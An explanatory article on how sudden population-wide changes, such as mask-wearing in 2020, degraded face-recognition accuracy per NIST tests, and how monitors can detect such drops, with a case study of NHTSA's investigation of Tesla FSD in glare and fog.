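# Sudden population-wide changes in appearance and how deployed AI systems can detect that their accuracy has fallen

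## What a sudden change in appearance does to a trained model

A machine-learning model learns from past examples, and its measured accuracy holds only for inputs that resemble them. Face-recognition models are widely used, and in 2020 their inputs changed within weeks. In YouGov's tracking survey (2020), 5% of Americans said in early March that they wore a face mask in public, and 49% said so by late April. The US government had recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April. *Factors Associated with Cloth Face Covering Use Among Adults* (Fisher, Barile and colleagues, 2020) found that, among people who had left home in the previous week, 61.9% wore a cloth face covering at least sometimes by 7–9 April and 76.4% by 11–13 May.

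The trouble had started earlier in China, where people in surgical masks could not unlock their phones or pay with their faces, as Chiu reported in *Face ID fails users*. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Coronavirus Beat Big Brother in China* (2020) quotes a resident who could not get home because a face-recognition gate stayed shut. The masks were enough to cause these failures without any fault in the software.

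### How face verification works

Face verification means deciding whether two photos show the same person. At an airport gate, a camera typically takes a new photo, the probe, and the system retrieves a stored one, the reference, for instance from a passport. The algorithm finds the face in each photo and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photos of the same person. It then compares the templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveller goes to a staffed desk.

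The threshold, T, determines two error rates. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, a study by the US standards institute NIST, compute both by counting:

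FNMR(T) = same-person scores below T ÷ all same-person scores

FMR(T) = different-person scores at or above T ÷ all different-person scores

Raising the threshold T keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine travellers. NIST sets T by choosing a false match rate (FMR), such as 1 in 100,000, and finding the score that only that fraction of different-person pairs reaches. Sometimes the algorithm produces no score because it finds no face in a photo or does not process the photo. NIST counts this "failure to template" as a low score, which raises FNMR and lowers FMR.

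Most operators set the threshold once and leave it. If masks then lower the scores of genuine pairs, more of those pairs fall below the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) rises while the false match rate (FMR) stays the same or even falls, so a gate can appear secure while it rejects a large share of the people it should admit.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The input distribution describes which inputs arrive and how often. Here, p(x) is the distribution of inputs x in the training data, q(x) is the distribution after deployment, and y is the correct answer. At the gate, x is a pair of photos and y is "same person" or "different people". Researchers classify the differences between training and deployment by what changes and what stays fixed.

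- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, so q(x) ≠ p(x), but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, so q(y|x) = p(y|x). Two hospitals may treat different mixes of patients while the same symptoms point to the same disease, an example from Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*.
- **Label shift:** the mix of answers changes, so q(y) ≠ p(y), but inputs with a given answer look as before, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). More impostors try the gate, and they look the way impostors always did. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) uses the name "target shift" for this.
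- **Concept shift:** the answer for a given input changes, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). In a recession, a loan applicant with the same file as last year's is likelier to default.

Masks belong under covariate shift, since a mask does not alter who is underneath it. But they are a hard case of it.

### The density ratio, and where it breaks down

Some covariate shifts are easy to allow for. Suppose a tenth of the old photos show people in glasses, and the share among travellers then rises to three tenths. Suppose also that the model errs on 10% of photos with glasses and 2% of photos without. Its old error rate was 2.8% and its new one is 4.4%, and the operator can work that out without collecting a single new answer. The trick is to give each old photo the weight

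w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is the density ratio. It is 3 for a photo with glasses and about 0.78 for one without. The weighted average of the old errors estimates the new error rate, because p(x) multiplied by w(x) is q(x). Statisticians call this importance weighting.

If one old photo in 10,000 shows a mask and half of all travellers then start wearing one, the ratio for masked faces is 5,000. A test set of 10,000 old photos with known answers contains about one masked face, and that photo accounts for half the total weight in the estimate. The estimated error rate for masked faces is therefore 0% if the model got that photo right and 100% if it didn't.

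The general version of this problem is an unbounded density ratio, meaning that the density of the new inputs divided by that of the training inputs has no upper limit. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) consider training inputs that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and new inputs that follow one with the same centre but a standard deviation of 10. In a training sample of m points, the most extreme point gets a weight of around m^0.99, so a few points outweigh the rest. They also trained classifiers on weighted data. When the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the new data, error stayed close to 50%, no better than chance, even with 5,000 training points. The classifiers learned well when the training data had 0.75 times the spread.

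Guarantees are possible even when the weights are unbounded. Those of Cortes and colleagues require a finite second moment, meaning that the average squared weight is finite. Liu and colleagues give a simple example in which old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and new ones have density −log(x). The density ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0, but its second moment is finite. Their method first compares the new inputs with a mixture of old and new ones. If new inputs make up a share α of the mixture, the ratio of the new density to the mixture density cannot exceed 1/α. They estimate this ratio, cap the estimate, and convert it back into the ordinary density ratio. Their guarantees require the ordinary ratio to have a finite moment of order somewhat above two.

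None of this helps in regions where the old data contain nothing. The support of a distribution is, loosely, the region where inputs can occur, and if q(x) is positive somewhere that p(x) is zero, the density ratio divides by zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) states the condition that importance weighting requires, which is that p(x) must be at least some fixed positive number ε wherever new inputs can fall, and shows what goes wrong without it. For example, suppose a square is cut into quarters, all the training points lie in the upper left and lower right, and the correct answer is "yes" in the upper half. A rule that says "yes" in the upper half and a rule that says "yes" in the left half both fit the training data perfectly, so those data give no way to choose between them. If the new points then fall in the lower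 left and upper right, the first rule gets every point right and the second gets every point wrong.

More data of the old kind would not have distinguished them either. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) argue in *Learning When to Stop* that when a policy learns by imitating an expert, even infinite training data cannot determine what the expert would do if the training and test situations do not overlap. Their example is a self-driving car trained only on dry, sunny roads that meets a blizzard. The lack of overlap also complicates the definitions above. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that a change in the answer for a given input is ill-defined if training included no such inputs, because there is no earlier p(y|x) to compare with. Calling masks a covariate shift is therefore partly an assumption, though a reasonable one.

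*Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under shift, reports an experiment close to the mask case. It used 10,000 synthetic old examples to estimate an average over 10,000 new ones. One irrelevant feature was present in every new example but in only a small fraction of the old ones. When that fraction was small enough, reweighting the old data gave a worse estimate than making no correction. An operator who reweighted unmasked photos in April 2020 could easily have got a worse estimate than one who left them unweighted.

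Masks also remove information, which is a separate problem from missing training data. In the study by Ngan and colleagues, the largest mask hid around 70% of the face, including the nose and mouth, which help to identify a person and may help the software detect a face. The phone maker Huawei had considered masks before the pandemic. Its vice president Bruce Lee wrote that a covered face left "too few feature points" to be secure, and that the company had given up on unlocking phones for people in masks or scarves, as Biometric Update reported. A developer can add masked faces to the training data, but the lower half of the face is still hidden, so some loss of accuracy probably remains.

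### What "sudden" and "population-wide" add

A sudden change across a population is more serious than one odd photo, and it leaves less time than a slow drift does to collect new examples and retrain the model. Mask use in the United States, for example, rose from 5% to 49% in about six weeks, so a team that checked accuracy once a month might have checked only twice in that period.

The errors also share a cause, so they are correlated and arrive together. A row of gates that handles 1,000 genuine travellers an hour with an FNMR of 1% sends about ten of them an hour to the staffed desk, and almost never more than twenty if the failures are independent. If masks push FNMR to 30%, the desk gets about 300 an hour. A rate of 30% is plausible, since NIST found rates between 20% and 50% with masks for some algorithms that did well on bare faces.

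Retrying becomes less effective. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing, because of a blink or a bad angle for example, two attempts in a row fail only 0.25% of the time. But a mask is still there on the second attempt and can cause the same failure again. Ngan and colleagues warn that retrying may not help when the failure is a systematic property of the algorithm.

A sudden change across a whole population makes it harder to find a comparison group. An engineer who suspects a faulty camera can check it against the one at the next gate, but people start wearing masks at every gate in the same weeks, and a comparison with last month mixes the effect of masks with that of everything else that changed. People still without masks could in principle serve as a comparison group, but the system would have to record who wears a mask, which requires someone to have thought of masks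 already. The two groups also differ in other ways. In the April survey by Fisher and colleagues, 73.9% of people in their thirties wore face coverings, compared with only 36.6% of those aged 65 or over (from small samples), so comparing masked with unmasked faces would partly have compared young with old.

Finally, all the affected systems may need their fallback at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes what happened to its driverless taxis in December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a car occasionally requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. These requests spiked and formed a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion until the company paused the service. The cars' ability to see was not the problem,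 and the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that the jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. Glare and fog, which figure in a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, can likewise affect many cars on the same roads at the same time.

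### One answer or the whole stream

Amodei and colleagues described the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), four years before the masks. They wrote that a model that meets a new distribution should often perform well, and should recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Their example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones yet often reports high confidence in its mistakes. They worried in particular about safety checks that are themselves trained models, because those can fail silently. They also objected that the covariate shift assumption is untestable, since the correct answers for the new inputs are missing. A later survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems.

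Recognising bad performance involves asking whether a particular answer should be trusted and whether the error rate of the whole stream has risen, and these questions need different tools.

The obvious way to judge a single answer is by the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 900 of 1,000 answers given at 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration depends on the set of inputs, so a developer who checks it on bare faces learns little about calibration on masked ones. A raw similarity score must be converted into a probability before its calibration can be checked.

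Other tools score how suspicious each input is, and researchers usually grade them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case, say a masked face, scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three masked faces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three bare ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the masked face scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though halving a calibrated model's confidences would ruin their calibration. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are. If one input in 1,000 is odd, a detector that catches 90% of odd inputs and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones raises about 110 false flags for each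 odd input it catches.

Evidence about the stream comes from many inputs together. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% may be invisible in any single photo but clear across 10,000, provided that somebody knows which answers were wrong. Often nobody knows, or they find out too late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a lender learns of a default months after making the loan. Engineers therefore watch the inputs for changes, although such changes correlate only weakly with lost accuracy. If every traveller bought a new hat, the inputs would shift, but the gates might work as well as ever. The operator cares about harmful shifts, those that raise the error rate beyond a stated tolerance. The monitor is the component that watches for them.

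How well a model's accuracy can be estimated also depends on why its inputs changed. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, and used importance weighting to estimate its F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 when subscribers really did listen less, but by 0.16 when a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half of them. In the second case, assuming that the score had not changed would have been off by only 0.09. The fault did not affect how much people listened, so a recorded zero no longer reliably meant that a subscriber had been inactive. Fog can cause the same problem for a camera if it hides a lorry and leaves an image much like that of an empty road. At a gate, unless the desk staff record who each rejected traveller turned out to be, nobody can tell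 from the log whether rejections have risen because travellers' appearance has changed or because more impostors are arriving.

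## Learn how the system fails, from the tests of face recognition on masked faces

Two NIST studies from 2020 give the most detailed record of what masks did to face recognition. NIST had been testing vendors' algorithms on the same set of photos since 2018, so it could draw masks on those photos and run the algorithms again. In July, Ngan and colleagues reported results for 89 algorithms that companies and universities had submitted by March 2020 without expecting a test on masks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published in November, covered 152 algorithms, 65 of them submitted since mid-March.

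### How the tests worked

Both studies used 6.2 million photos from US government files. The reference photos were about a million portraits from applications for immigration benefits, taken by staff in an office against a white background. The probes were 5.2 million webcam photos of travellers entering the country. Border staff took these in a hurry, so some heads were tilted and some faces were dark against a bright background. Software located the main points of each face and drew a single-colour mask over the lower part. Because NIST had each photo with and without a mask, it could attribute any rise in errors to the mask.

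The test involved 3.2 million same-person comparisons and 200 million different-person comparisons. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 on bare faces and kept the same threshold for masked faces, as most operators would have done.

### Similar on bare faces, very different on masked ones

On bare faces, the best algorithms had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of about 0.3%, meaning they wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine travellers. When the traveller wore the largest mask in the new photo being checked, the best FNMR was about 5%. Many algorithms had rates of 20% to 50%, including some that were below 1% on bare faces. One from the developer Tevian went from 0.6% to 50.4% with a wide, light-blue mask of typical height.

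In the July tables, an algorithm's error rate on bare faces was a poor guide to its error rate on masked ones. Deepglint-002 and dahua-004 had FNMRs of 0.39% and 0.38% on bare faces, so a buyer comparing them in early 2020 would have had no reason to prefer either on those figures. Under that same typical mask, deepglint-002 rejected 2.37% of genuine travellers and dahua-004 rejected 17.84%. At a gate with 10,000 genuine attempts a day, that is 237 false rejections against 1,784. The rankings changed too, with paravision-004 moving from 31st on bare faces to second under this mask.

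The gap would have shown up early in the pandemic. YouGov's survey put mask use among Americans at 5% in early March 2020. If the same share of travellers wore masks, all of this one kind, and the wearers were otherwise like everyone else, daily rejections would rise from 38 to about 125 with dahua-004, which an operator could hardly miss. With deepglint-002 they would rise from 39 to about 49, and chance alone often moves a count of that size by six or more. At 49% mask use, the late-April figure, the counts would be about 890 and 136. The algorithm that performs worse on masked faces is therefore easier to catch, at least from its rejections.

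### Height, shape and colour

NIST drew masks at three heights. The lowest stopped below the nose, the middle one covered the nose in the usual way and the highest reached almost to the eyes. For the median algorithm in the July study, these multiplied the FNMR by about 10, 25 and 36. NIST included the lowest position, an unusual way to wear a mask, because an operator could ask people to pull their masks down for a moment. Masks as wide as the face generally caused about twice as many false rejections as rounder N95-type masks.

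Mask colour also affected accuracy, and nobody has explained why. Most algorithms in the July study did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones. The November study added red and white, and many algorithms had higher error rates with red and black than with light blue and white. Cyberlink-005 rejected 13.7% of travellers in light-blue masks, 13.2% in white ones and 42.9% in red ones, so a crowd of football supporters in red masks could triple the rejections at a gate that used it. Dahua-004 went against the general pattern, rejecting fewer travellers in black masks (11.9%) than in light-blue ones (17.8%).

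A gate's error rate can change even if the share of travellers wearing masks stays the same. If people switched from round masks to wide ones, false rejections might double, and a monitor that only counted masks would miss the change. An error rate for "masked faces" applies to one mix of masks, and the mix people wear can change with supply, fashion or official advice.

### Newer software did better, but not always

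By November 2020, some developers had adapted their algorithms to masks. Idemia's algorithm from October 2019 rejected 64.7% of travellers with the typical light-blue mask, and its successor from July 2020 rejected 5.4%. Tevian's new version cut its rate from 50.4% to 5.5%. In the best cases, FNMR rose from 0.3–0.5% on bare faces to 2.4–5% on masked ones. Ngan and colleagues compare these masked rates with the state of the art on bare faces in mid-2017. In their October 2020 slides, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, they put the setback at two to three years.

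Progress across the field was slower, with the median FNMR on masked faces only about 25% lower for the newer algorithms than for the older ones. Some newer algorithms with an FNMR below 1% on unmasked faces still rejected between 10% and 40% of masked travellers. NIST did not know which developers had designed their software to handle masks.

Rank One Computing's software got worse at recognising masked faces between the version it submitted in June 2020 and the one it submitted in November. Both versions rejected 0.65% of travellers with bare faces, but under the typical light-blue mask the June version rejected 34.5% and the November version 54.5%. An operator who tested the update only on bare faces before installing it would have seen no difference. Against the general trend, the November version also rejected fewer travellers under the highest mask (39.2%) than under the middle one,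 so it would be risky to test one kind of mask and assume that smaller ones are easier. I think it makes sense for anyone who buys or runs such a system to test every update on masked faces too.

### When both photos show a mask

With a mask only on the probe, the FMR usually fell slightly, by less than a factor of two. The November study also tested masks on both photos. For many algorithms the FNMR was then lower than with one mask, but for most of them the FMR rose to between 10 and 100 times its earlier level at the same threshold. NIST named two exceptions, idemia-006 and pensees-001, whose FMR stayed roughly constant for every combination of masked and unmasked photos. Deepglint-002, the most accurate algorithm with masked probes, was not one of them.

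NIST does not explain the rise. A plausible reason is that the masks make two masked photos look alike, which raises the similarity score whether or not the faces belong to the same person. This would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold. If this is the reason, the drawn masks may exaggerate the effect, because real masks vary more than computer-drawn ones of a single design.

A face recognition system can easily end up with reference photos of people wearing masks. An airport might photograph masked travellers at check-in and compare them with that photo at the gate, while they are still masked. A phone owner whose face no longer unlocks the phone might store a new photo with the mask on. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* warns that a stranger would then be much more likely to unlock it. In both cases, an obvious way to reduce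 false rejections creates a security problem. NIST outlines a safer design, which detects masks and compares only the eye region when either photo shows one.

### What a gate's log would show

A gate might handle 10,000 genuine attempts a day and, to keep the arithmetic simple, 1,000 attempts by impostors. An FNMR of 0.3%, the rate for bare faces, means 30 wrongful rejections a day, while 5%, the best result with the largest mask, means 500. The log also includes rejected impostors, so total rejections rise from about 1,030 to about 1,500 a day. Staff would notice the queue at their desk on the first morning, even if they did not yet know the cause.

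False matches are harder to notice. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the gate faces 1,000 impostors a day and admits one every 100 days on average. If masks on both photos multiply the FMR by 100, it admits one a day. The log records that person as an ordinary traveller, among roughly 10,000 others, so staff who rechecked 100 random admissions a day would find an impostor about once every 100 days. An operator who had just switched to masked references might see rejections fall and conclude that the gate was working again.

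Waiting for enough impostors would take too long, because the gate would need almost 550 years to match the 200 million different-person comparisons in NIST's test. But an operator with permission to use the photos can compare different travellers with one another. A thousand masked photos of different people make 499,500 pairs, which should produce about five false matches at the original rate and about 500 at 100 times that rate. The pairs are not independent, because each photo appears in many of them, but an increase that large would still be easy to see.

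### Refusals and low scores

Some algorithms produced no template from photos of masked faces. NIST measured this failure to template on samples of 10,000 photos for each kind of mask. Four algorithms failed on every photo, and NIST did not test them further. About thirty others failed on almost none. The following figures from Ngan and colleagues are for the wide, light-blue mask of typical height.

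| Algorithm | FNMR, bare faces | FNMR, masked probes | Masked photos without a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepglint-002 | 0.39% | 2.37% | 1.2% |
| dahua-004 | 0.38% | 17.84% | 12.6% |
| imperial-002 | 0.55% | 13.50% | 0.0% |
| idemia-005 | 1.11% | 64.69% | 0.7% |
| s1-001 | 2.77% | 94.59% | 93.0% |

Neither S1-001 nor Idemia-005 would have been usable at a gate in 2020, but they failed in different ways. S1-001 produced no template for 93% of masked photos, so an operator who logged those failures would have had a clear warning within minutes. Idemia-005 processed almost every photo but gave most genuine pairs a low score, as it would an impostor. NIST counts both kinds of failure as rejections, which is the right way to measure how many people a gate turns away, but it hides whether the algorithm gave any sign that the photo was a problem.

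A gate should therefore log missing templates separately from low scores. The operator can count them without knowing the correct answers. Refusing a photo is a crude form of selective prediction, in which a model answers some inputs and declines the others. But the refusal rate is a poor guide to how hard the photos are, and an operator who watched only refusals could mistake a fall in accuracy for an improvement. When NIST replaced the middle light-blue mask with the highest one, dahua-004's refusals fell from 12.6% to 9.4% while its FNMR rose from 17.8% to 20.3%.

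Dahua's next version, from August 2020, refused almost no masked photos and had an FNMR of 6.6%. It must have matched many of the photos that the old version refused, perhaps half or more. That was good for travellers, but an alarm based on refusals would have stopped working on the day of the update.

Missing templates are also easy to undercount. Some algorithms fail without returning an error code and instead return a default template that looks valid to other software. NIST caught these by treating any template smaller than 60 bytes as a failure. An algorithm can also mistake something else in the photo for a face and make a normal-sized template from it, which a size check would miss. Subtracting the refusal rate from the FNMR doesn't give the share of low scores, because the two rates come from different sets of photos. For Tevian's older algorithm, the sampled refusal rate was 65%,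 higher than its FNMR of 50.4%.

Image-quality scores rate how suitable a photo is for recognition, but poor scores do not always predict matching failures. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports this finding from tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the UN refugee agency. An operator who used the scores as a warning sign could get false alarms from photos that the algorithm handles well.

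### Real masks and real cameras

NIST added its masks after the photos were taken, so its tests could not show how masks affect the camera. A dark mask reflects less light, and a camera that adjusts its exposure may overexpose the area around the eyes. With a white mask, the camera may underexpose it. Some cameras also detect a face before they focus, and a mask may prevent them from finding one.

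DHS tested face recognition with real masks at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, where 582 volunteers walked up to the cameras one at a time in a setup that roughly imitated an airport. The test covered six camera systems and 13 matching systems. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports that the median system identified about 77% of people in masks, the best identified 96% and the worst 4%. The worst result without masks was 11%, so at least one system performed poorly even on uncovered faces. These rates are not directly comparable with NIST's, because they measure the whole system, including the camera.

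The camera failed to take a usable image in 14% of attempts with masks, against 6% without. The algorithm then failed to find a face in only another 1% of masked cases. Much of the loss therefore seems to have occurred before the matching software received an image. A gate's log that starts when the algorithm receives a photo will omit these failures, so the log should start when a person steps up to the camera.

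Masks can also affect iris recognition, a possible fallback for face recognition because masks leave the eyes uncovered. The one iris system at the rally collected an image from 80% of people without masks but from only two thirds of people with them.

The NIST studies have other gaps. Their masks fitted each face and had no patterns or logos, and the tests left out eye protection. The travellers were mostly facing the camera and trying to be recognised, so the results are weak evidence about surveillance footage. Both studies covered only one-to-one comparison, not searches of a large database. NIST also put off measuring whether masks affected some demographic groups more than others. An average FNMR of 5% could hide a much higher rate for one group, which an operator would have to measure separately. Ngan and colleagues advise system owners to test their own algorithm on their own images,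 with real masks.

### Results since 2020

NIST kept the masked-face test open, and the results improved a great deal. Samsung SDS's *Brightics Visual Search Claims 6th Place in NIST FRVT “Face Mask Effects” Category* lists an FNMR of 1.76% for its algorithm in May 2022 and 1.27% that September, at the same FMR of 1 in 100,000 that NIST used in 2020. The September result ranked only sixth, but its error rate was well below the best 2020 figure for the typical light-blue mask. The company's results on bare faces depended heavily on the setting. In May 2022 it ranked fifth in a test on visa and border photos and 156th in one on kiosk photos, where its FNMR was 26%.

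The newest masked-face figures appear to date from December 2023, when Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* summarised results for 263 algorithms from NIST's renamed test programme. The best FNMR was 0.60% with masked probes and 0.13% without. Neurotechnology's own algorithm had 0.75% and 0.21%, whereas its January 2020 version had rejected 34.5% of travellers with the typical light-blue mask. The company gives the FMR as 1 in a million, ten times stricter than in 2020. A stricter threshold normally raises the FNMR, so the improvement is probably real, even though the mix of masks may differ.

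At the gate with 10,000 genuine attempts a day, the algorithm with the best 2023 figures would make 13 false rejections if nobody wore masks and 60 if everyone wore them. Whether that increase is harmful depends on the operator's tolerance. If the operator accepts a false rejection rate of 1%, masks would be harmless for this algorithm, but the same change in the photos would push most algorithms from early 2020 far above that limit.

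Biometric Update reported that NIST paused its face tests in 2025 to update its computers and bring in new datasets, and planned to restart them on 8 September. The one-to-one test was running again by September 2026. That month, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found that the leading algorithms had changed but accuracy still differed between demographic groups.

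## Decide what must be detected and how soon, from the record of driving in glare and fog

When a face recognition gate starts rejecting travellers, staff have hours to deal with the queue, but a driver on a motorway has only seconds to react. The designer of a car's monitor must therefore decide in advance how quickly it has to raise an alarm. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating one such monitor, in Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

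Tesla's FSD steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, and it relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021. With the camera-only design, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when conditions have impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

### What the investigation has found so far

The case began with four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had changed that description, and *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that the system fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. The change matters for writing requirements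 because a car that drives poorly in fog may still be acceptable if the driver learns of it in time.

By then the count had reached nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

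The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weak support for the update, because it apparently would not have changed the other six. But the nine crashes are also a biased sample. When a monitor warns a driver in time, there is usually no crash to investigate, so nobody can work out from these cases how often the system succeeds.

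The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing the relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. An operator can easily avoid both problems by recording the monitor's version and the visibility conditions with every incident.

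On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and added six recent incidents for review. It is concerned about both the original system and the updated one. The investigation is ongoing, and NHTSA has not found a defect. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

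In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The case still appeared to be open in early December, with no outcome announced.

### Tesla's position

Tesla argues that the driver is responsible. According to a news story that FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, reposted in January 2026, the company has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warned drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. This is a serious argument for fog, because an attentive driver can see it without an alert. The argument is weaker for glare, which may blind a camera while a driver with the sun visor down can still see well. A driver also cannot easily tell that the software has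 lost track of the car in front.

Tesla also defends its cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In April 2025, Tesla said a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the test results behind that statement and everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

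Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that one later answer has no public version. A buyer who wants figures like these from a vendor should therefore require them in the contract.

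NHTSA's questions are public, however. Its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is close to a specification for a monitor, although the agency wrote it for an investigation.

### List the conditions, including those the monitor will miss

NHTSA separates conditions that the car can correct for from those that it cannot. Wipers can clear rain, headlights can light a dark road, and a camera may be able to compensate for a bright light by changing its exposure. The investigation concerns conditions that the car cannot correct for, such as airborne dust or light too strong for the camera to adjust to.

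Glare can fall on either side of that line, so a requirement that names only "glare" is too vague to test. It needs a measure of severity. NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies an object in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer can test a requirement such as "raise an alarm when the cameras can no longer detect a stopped car at 150 metres". This version also covers conditions that nobody thought to name, if the monitor measures detection distance rather than just detecting fog.

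The system must also detect problems with the camera lens itself. Electrek reports that condensation can form inside Tesla's camera housings and that the system sometimes fails to detect it. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), a separate case about a parking feature, also includes the car's response to a blocked camera in its statement of the problem.

For each condition, NHTSA wants to know whether the system recognises it and stays engaged, recognises it and hands control to the driver, or cannot recognise it. The last case is the hardest for a developer to identify, because the monitor's log has no entry for what it missed. The developer needs evidence from outside the monitor, for instance from people who review stored video or from a second kind of sensor on a few test cars.

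The letter suggests why gaps are likely. NHTSA asks about two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how large their training, validation and test datasets are and how many examples of fog, glare and dust each dataset contains. These questions suggest that both versions are trained models, the kind of safety check that Amodei and colleagues worried could fail silently. They may also fail in the same conditions as the driving software.

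### Work out the time budget

NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise a condition after the condition first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The first two intervals make up the detection delay. NHTSA also asks what actions the car takes in the meantime, such as braking.

These intervals matter because the car keeps moving at full speed until the brakes come on. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), the monitor needs one second to detect fog and alert the driver, and the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. These times are assumptions, not measurements of Tesla's system. The car covers 30 × (1 + 3) = 120 metres before the brakes come on. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres, so the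 car needs 195 metres to stop.

Suppose that the fog limits visibility to 100 metres and that a lorry has stopped 100 metres inside the fog bank. A driver relying on the alert would hit the lorry at full speed. Even a perfect monitor with no delay would barely help, because the driver would start braking only after 90 metres and would hit the lorry at about 28 metres per second instead of 30.

So a faster monitor cannot meet the requirement here. The car must either detect the fog bank before entering it or enter it more slowly. With the same four-second delay, it could stop within 100 metres from a speed of at most about 18 metres per second, or 65 km/h. A requirement for the monitor must therefore include a maximum speed that decreases as visibility does.

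The car could also start slowing down before the driver reacts. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, during the three seconds the driver takes to react, the total stopping distance falls from 195 metres to 159. If the software disengaged at the moment of the alert, neither it nor the driver would control the car for up to 90 metres. The software should stay engaged after the alert for at least as long as a slow driver needs to take over.

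Stopping is also an unsafe default on a fast road. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it isn't known whether false alarms contributed.

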